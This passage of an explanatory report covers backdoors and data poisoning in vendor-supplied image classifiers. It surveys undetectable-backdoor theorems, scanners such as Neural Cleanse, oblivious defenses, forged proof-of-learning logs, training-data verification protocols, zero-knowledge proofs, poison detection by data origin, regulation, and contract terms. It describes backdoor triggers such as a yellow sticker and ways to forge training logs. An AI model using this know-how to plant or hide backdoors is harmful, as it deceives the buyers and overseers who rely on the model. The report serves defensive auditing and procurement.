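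In tests on three network designs and three image collections, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on one collection of everyday pictures. Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, on a scale where guessing scores 0. But the attack lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer might notice. The proof also compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has noise added to its weights, and honest vendors don't normally add such noise. A device maker with the original model could see that somebody had altered the weights, even if it couldn't tell whether the alteration included a backdoor.

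### Could a labeling contractor do the same?

All of these constructions require control over the weights or over the random numbers used in training. A dishonest vendor has that control, but a labeling contractor or someone who uploads pictures to the web does not. Goldwasser and colleagues judge from experience, without a proof, that poisoning the data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing methods can often identify poisoned examples from the traces they leave inside the trained model.

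Access to the weights also helps against the single-example attack that Peinemann and colleagues analyzed. If the attack uses a pixel that is black in every clean picture, no test on clean inputs can detect it, but an inspector who read the weights would find that the model relies on that pixel when it should have no influence.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that without some assumption about the training data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor planted by poisoning from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if every truck with a yellow sticker is labeled "van", perhaps some vans really do look like that. More computing power wouldn't help, because the data doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart. Khaddaj and colleagues add the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and from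 this they derive a detector with a mathematical guarantee. A device maker usually can't run it, because it needs the training data.

So no theorem rules out an inspector finding the contractor's yellow sticker. The difficulty is practical, because no existing detector reliably covers every narrow condition the contractor might have chosen.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, answer the earlier theorem with an analogy to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ (so that results wrap around, as on a clock) but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, pick a random number $u$ and compute

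$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

The two $u$'s cancel, so the answer is $x+y$ if all three steps are right. One attempt fails about 39% of the time, but the majority answer from 101 attempts is wrong at most about 1% of the time. Corrupting the program's answer for one particular $x$ and $y$ doesn't help an attacker, because the program only receives random-looking inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the same approach works for models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for some yes-or-no decisions, such as those a shallow decision tree can make. They assume nothing about the model's internal structure and don't need its weights. But labels for photographs of vehicles don't follow any such formula, so adding and subtracting random pictures can't recover the label of a truck. The method is more promising for a sensor that turns a few measurements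 into an estimate. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

Randomized smoothing is a simpler remedy that averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. The 2022 paper proved that this neutralizes backdoors whose triggers are small compared with the alterations. The 2024 paper explains that it isn't a general solution, because an attacker can corrupt the answers for every input near the chosen one. If the model classifies a truck with a sticker as a van, it will probably do the same for a slightly blurred or speckled copy.

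In 2024, Christiano and colleagues treated the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. Like Goldwasser and colleagues, who compare this work with their own, they found that defense is possible for some kinds of function and impossible for others.

### What a clean result is worth

A test that finds nothing changes the odds of a backdoor by a simple ratio:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{share of backdoored models that pass}}{\text{share of clean models that pass}}$$

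The table applies this to the results from Cheng and colleagues and from Ma and colleagues. It assumes that one model in 1,000 has the backdoor in question and that each scanner wrongly flags 10% of clean models. In the first three rows, the share of backdoors each scanner catches then follows from its accuracy.

| Possible backdoor | Scanner | Share caught | Chance of the backdoor after a clean result |
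|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on any sign | Neural Cleanse | 86% | 1 in 6,400 |
| Patch on one class of sign | Neural Cleanse | 16% | 1 in 1,070 |
| Patch on one class of sign | BEAGLE | 90% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Trigger that needs rain | Neural Cleanse | 0% | No lower than before |

A clean scan can be good evidence that a model lacks one kind of backdoor but almost no evidence that it lacks another, even when the same sticker triggers both. Using several scanning tools helps only if they detect different kinds of backdoor.

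Testing can rule out an unknown trigger if a device has very few possible inputs. If a sensor reports three readings with 64 levels each, the model can receive only 262,144 different inputs. The slow board from the VECODI experiments could run the model on all of them in about three and a half days. If an engineer knew the right answer for each input and the model kept no memory of earlier readings, this test would rule out any trigger in the readings, but not one in the hardware.

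A tester can certify the result of a limited search of a camera's model, but neither the experiments nor the theorems would support a certificate that the model has no backdoor. For example, the tester might report that it searched the installed file for trigger patches up to a certain size, on each pair of classes, using pictures taken in dry daylight, and found none that worked more than half the time. The report should also state how many planted backdoors of that kind the same scan caught in comparable models.

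## What can a vendor prove, or be required to prove, about its training data?

Testing can't rule out every trigger, so a device maker may ask the vendor what data the model was trained on. The file's signature shows only who released the model and that nobody has changed it since, not what data it was trained on. Vendors usually describe their data in a model card, but *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observes that developers' claims there tend to be general and unverifiable.

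Researchers have developed several ways for a vendor to back up the statement "we trained this model on these 60,000 pictures and no others". They range from logs that an outsider can partly re-run to mathematical proofs of every calculation. Even a perfect proof would not show whether the pictures were clean.

### A training log that an outsider can re-run

An outsider could check the vendor's statement by repeating the whole training run, but that would take as much computation as the original, and the result wouldn't match exactly because graphics processors introduce small random differences. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed repeating only parts of the run.

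The vendor saves a copy of the weights every $k$ training steps. It also records which pictures it used at each step, a hash of those pictures, and the training settings. To check a stretch of the log, the verifier loads the saved weights $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps on the listed pictures, and compares the result $W'_{t+k}$ with the vendor's next saved copy. The stretch passes if the distance between them is small enough:

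$$d(W'_{t+k},\,W_{t+k})\le\delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ allows for the random differences. To save work, the verifier checks only the $Q$ largest changes in each pass through the data, because a forger's shortcuts would probably show up as large jumps. If the vendor started from a base model, the log must include a similar log for that model, so the chain of logs can reach back to the base model's supplier.

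The vendor can keep its pictures private until the verifier asks for them. If each pass has $S$ steps and the vendor makes $E$ passes, Jia and colleagues estimate the share of the data it will have to reveal as

$$1-\left(1-\frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}$$

Suppose the vehicle classifier's vendor makes 50 passes of 1,000 steps each, and the verifier checks one stretch per pass. If the vendor saves the weights every 100 steps, it must reveal over 99% of its pictures. Saving every 10 steps reduces this to about 39% but requires 5,000 saved copies instead of 500. For a model with 5 million weights, the 5,000 copies take up about 100 gigabytes, which is affordable to store.

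Jia and colleagues were mainly concerned with ownership disputes and outsourced training, where someone might claim credit for training they didn't do. They argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as training the model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) disproved this with forged logs that passed the check and took a fraction of the computing needed for earlier forgeries.

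One weakness is the tolerance, because a forger can invent a series of saved weights that move towards the finished model in steps smaller than $\delta$. An earlier attack of this kind worked only when the saved copies were far apart, which the verifier can forbid, but Fang and colleagues found no way to set the tolerance that provably separates forged steps from honest ones. The other weakness is the rule for choosing which steps to check. If a forger knows that the verifier looks at the largest changes, they can make a few honest steps large and fake the rest. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how deep networks learn.

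### Checking that no other data went in

A dishonest vendor has a real model and a real training log, so it doesn't need to fake the work of training. It wants to present a log that omits the poisoned data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol for this problem, in which the vendor may use any amount of computing power.

The vendor hands over its data, code and saved weights. Besides re-running some stretches, the verifier uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For an example $d$ and saved weights $W$, the memorization score is

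$$\mathcal{M}(d,W)=\text{average error on held-out data}-\text{error on } d$$

On average, this score is highest in the first copy saved after the model trained on $d$. If the score for some data doesn't peak where the vendor claims to have used it, the log is suspect. This test only requires running the model, so the verifier can apply it to every stretch.

The protocol also stops the vendor from choosing the initial weights or the order of the training examples. A program hashes every example, combines the hashes into one number, and uses that number to generate both. Changing one pixel of one picture would change the whole order. A vendor that trained on one dataset therefore can't easily find another that would have produced the same weights under the protocol.

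Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on a language model with 124 million weights that they trained themselves, and on others with up to 1 billion weights, using published training records. Checking 1% of the examples in each stretch added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any stretches the verifier re-runs. The tests detected logs that joined parts of two training runs and logs with invented steps, and could also detect that a vendor had left out 5% of the data it claimed to have used.

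Secret additions are harder to detect. The memorization test missed them because a verifier can't check whether the model memorized data that the verifier has never seen. When the researchers added 5% of a different kind of text to one stretch of training, the weights changed by an unusual amount, and re-running the stretch confirmed the mismatch. But Choi and colleagues say that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would escape detection, and that the protocol cannot yet spot inserted backdoors. A few hundred stickered pictures among 60,000 are well under 1% of the data.

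Choi and colleagues expect that their memorization tests may need changes for models trained with many passes over a small dataset, as image classifiers like a camera's usually are.

### Training inside attested hardware

The vendor could instead train the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read or alter. The environment can sign a statement that a certain program ran there, just as a camera attests to its software. If the program also hashes its inputs and outputs, the vendor can show that this training code turned this folder of pictures and this base model into these weights.

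Until recently, such environments existed mainly on ordinary processors, which are too slow for large training runs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that training entirely inside such an environment is often impractical, and proposes a compromise for older equipment. A small trusted core holds the model and the random numbers, while an untrusted graphics processor does the heavy calculation. The core repeats a random sample of that work to catch cheating.

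Newer graphics processors can join the protected environment, which according to *PAL*M* (2026) has made it possible to run heavy calculations such as training there. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), on current hardware the main processor and the graphics processor each produce signed evidence, the connection between them is encrypted, and the graphics processor releases its keys only after its evidence has passed the check.

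This approach suits large models better than the cryptographic proofs described next, because the hardware does the ordinary calculation at close to normal speed. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected environment. The vendor also has to plan for attestation before training, since the hardware can't verify a run that has already happened elsewhere.

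### Cryptographic proofs of training

A vendor can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a buyer that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers. The vendor first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints of its pictures and weights that prevent it from swapping in different files later. It then expresses each training step as a large set of equations and produces a proof that the committed pictures and weights satisfy them. The buyer can usually check the proof in seconds or less, and doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

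Producing the proof takes far longer than the training because it must account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The work fits on one 80-gigabyte processor only because the program handles one layer at a time.

For small models, the time needed to prove a training update varies widely between systems. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, proved each update of a network with 10 million weights in under a second. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, needed 22 minutes per update for an image classifier of the same size. Their system also combines the proofs of all the updates into one, which the buyer can check in about a tenth of a second however long the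 training lasted.

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) worked with MobileNet, a family of image classifiers often used on phones and cameras. They put the price of auditing an image classifier at as little as $108. Their proofs cover training in a special fixed-point arithmetic, so a vendor couldn't add one later to a model it had trained in the usual way.

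Proofs for large language models mostly cover fine-tuning with a small adapter. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles models with up to 13 billion weights, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar system. In both, the base model stays fixed and the proof covers only the adapter's training, so it doesn't cover poisoning of the base model.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *zkLLMPoT* that proving every training step of a large language model is impractical with current techniques. Their system proves a test score instead. The vendor commits to its weights, an auditor then chooses the test, and the vendor proves how the committed model scored. This order prevents the vendor from tuning the model to the test. But the proof doesn't cover the training data, so a model with a backdoor can still pass.

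The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the times are only a rough guide:

| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One training step | 10 million weights | Under 1 s for 64 examples |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | All steps so far | 10 million weights | 22 min per step of 16 examples |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Training on one picture | MobileNet | 48 to 328 s, depending on precision |
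| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of adapter training | Language model | 17 to 31 s |
| Liao and colleagues | One step of adapter training | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 s |
| Liang and colleagues | Most of the work behind one test score | 13 billion weights | 131 s |

Proving one pass through 60,000 pictures would take about 16 minutes at the speed in the first row, 57 days at that in the second, and at least 33 days at that in the third. Vendors can divide some of this work among many machines. Proving an adapter run of 10,000 steps on one processor would take two to four weeks at the speeds in the fifth row, roughly a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning itself.

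### A true record of dirty data

Like a signature, even the best of these proofs would be valid for a model trained on the labeling contractor's poisoned images of stickered trucks, because the vendor did train on the data it committed to. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that their system does not protect against data poisoning.

The proofs would stop a dishonest vendor from showing an auditor a clean folder of training data after training on a different one. The vendor would have to leave the stickered pictures in the folder, where the auditor might find them, or disguise them as harmless pictures.

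A commitment also lets outsiders ask questions about the training data later. In the system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, an outsider can send the vendor a program to run on the committed data, and the vendor returns the answer with a proof that it ran the program correctly. If somebody discovered the yellow-sticker trigger, the toll operator could ask how many pictures labeled "van" contain a yellow patch near the tailgate, and the vendor could answer without revealing any of the pictures.

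### Using the origin of the data to find the poison

Knowing where each example came from can also help a vendor find poison before training the final model. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues) describes a method developed at IBM for networks of sensors. In the paper's example, a regulator puts sensors around factories to learn how emissions affect air quality. A factory's managers can't forge a sensor's identity, but they can release a harmful chemical beside it on days when the air is clean, so the model learns that the chemical is harmless.

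An attacker can usually reach only some of the sources, so the poison tends to come in clusters. The method groups the data by origin, such as sensor or factory, and trains the model with and without each group. If $a(D)$ is accuracy on trusted test data after training on dataset $D$, the effect of removing group $g$ is

$$\Delta_g=a(D\setminus g)-a(D)$$

A large positive $\Delta_g$ means the model is better without that group. To decide how large is suspicious, the researchers repeated the comparison 20 times with groups of trusted data. They then removed any group whose $\Delta_g$ was more than one standard deviation above the average for the trusted groups.

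In simulations with a simple classifier, ten honest devices and two dishonest ones, the method needed at least 100 trusted examples to help at all, and with 380 it did nearly as well as removing exactly the poisoned data. In another simulation with 300 trusted examples, it still improved the classifier when seven of ten devices sent poisoned data.

A second version needs no trusted data. It tests each group's effect on data from all the other groups, so a device can't influence its own assessment. On handwritten digits, this version helped only when less than a quarter of the data was poisoned.

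One dishonest device can also hide another. In one simulation, device A's data shifted the classifier's decision boundary, and device B sent examples that were classified "correctly" only because of that shift. Removing A's data lowered accuracy from 89% to 78%, so A looked honest. B still looked suspicious, so the remedy is to remove B and test A again, although repeated testing takes much more computing when there are many devices.

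A camera vendor could treat each labeling contractor as a group. With five contractors, it would have to train six models. This should expose a contractor who relabeled many trucks as vans, especially if the vendor compares accuracy on trucks alone. But Baracaldo and colleagues tested only poison that lowers accuracy, and removing a batch that planted the sticker backdoor would barely change accuracy.

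The vendor might get further by running trigger inversion on all six models. If a small patch made five of them label every vehicle a "van" but had no such effect on the model trained without one contractor's pictures, the vendor would have reason to suspect those pictures. Baracaldo and colleagues did not try this. The method would also depend on the poison coming from one identifiable source, and someone who uploads pictures to the web can spread them across many accounts.

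### What laws and standards require

Few device makers will receive any of this evidence unless they or a regulator demand it. The main rules and guidance differ in whom they bind and in how far they reach into the training data:

| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | From when | Does it reach training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of most connected products sold in the EU, but not of cars or medical devices | Component checks from 11 December 2027 | Only indirectly |
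| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems and, through written agreements, many of their suppliers | 2 August 2026 or 2027 in the original text | Yes |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator adopts it | Available now | Yes, especially public data |
| *AI Data Security*, from US, UK and allied agencies | Nobody | May 2025 | Yes |
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Makers of connected medical devices | March 2023 | No, it asks for a list of software components |

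The Cyber Resilience Act would cover the traffic camera. Article 13 requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that components from other companies don't compromise a product's security. The Act's introductory text suggests checks such as reviewing a component's update history, looking it up in public vulnerability databases and running extra security tests. A vehicle classifier with a hidden sticker backdoor could pass all of these. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, so a manufacturer that discovers someone using such a backdoor may already have to report it.

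Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. Article 10 covers how they manage their data, including where it came from and how it was labeled. Article 25 requires providers and their component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt from this requirement unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

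Many AI-based medical monitors would count as high-risk. A camera that only sorts vehicles for billing probably wouldn't, and cars come mainly under separate vehicle-approval rules. The Act's original dates for high-risk systems are 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act's current consolidated text shows whether the dates have changed.

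ETSI, a European standards body, based its standard on a voluntary code that the UK government published in January 2025. Under the code, developers should record where and when they got public training data, because people usually discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. A vendor with this record that hears about a poisoned website can check whether it used any pictures from that site.

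*AI Data Security* advises buyers to consider asking suppliers of datasets and large base models for a formal certificate that the data contains no known compromised material. Such a certificate covers only what the vendor knows, so a vendor deceived by a contractor can sign it in good faith.

### What to put in the contract

For a product like the toll camera, the contract is likely to matter more than the law. These terms follow from the evidence on poisoning and on the methods for checking training data:

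- The vendor lists every source of pictures and labels, including contractors, web collections and the base model, and supplies a hash for each batch.
- The vendor keeps the pictures and the training log for as long as the product is in use.
- The vendor supplies the full-precision model and several reference models of the same design, ideally each trained without one contractor's batch.
- The vendor gives notice before it retrains the model, changes the base model or hires a new labeling contractor, so that the device maker can repeat its tests.
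- An independent auditor may inspect a random sample of the labels and re-run parts of the training. The vendor hands over the hashes of its log before the auditor chooses which parts.
- If anybody finds poison in one of the sources, the vendor tells every affected customer within a fixed number of days, retrains the model, and pays an agreed share of the recall.

Some of these terms work only with an honest vendor. A dishonest one could supply reference models that all have the same backdoor, so the delivered model would look normal beside them. The recall term works even if nobody can tell who planted the poison, because the vendor pays either way and so has a reason to watch its contractors.

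### Vendors' objections

Vendors will object that their data is a trade secret. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) acknowledges that commercial concerns may make developers reluctant to reveal training records and weights. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues add that using an outside auditor is seldom practical, because the auditor would see the trade secrets and both sides would have to trust the same firm. Privacy law may also hinder disclosure if a vendor's pictures show faces or license plates.

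A device maker can reply that it doesn't need a copy of the data. Choi and colleagues suggest that the vendor could disclose only hashes and load the pictures onto a secure, disconnected cluster that both sides trust, where the verifier runs its checks. A list of contractors and dates would reveal even less. Secrecy about the weights is a weak objection when the model will be installed in 50,000 cameras on public roads.

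The objection about cost is valid for some methods. No vendor will accept a thousandfold increase in computing for a product with modest margins, and auditors who understand machine learning are expensive. Keeping records costs much less. At 200 kilobytes per picture, the 60,000 pictures would take up 12 gigabytes, and the protocol by Choi and colleagues requires hardly any change to training beyond fixing the order of the data and saving the random seeds. A vendor that refuses to keep these records would have trouble investigating a poisoning case for itself.

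Bargaining power may be a bigger obstacle than either. A small camera company can't dictate terms to a vendor with thousands of customers, but several device makers could agree on the same terms and ask for them together. A company that downloads a free model has no contract, and its publisher may owe the company nothing under the AI Act's exemption.
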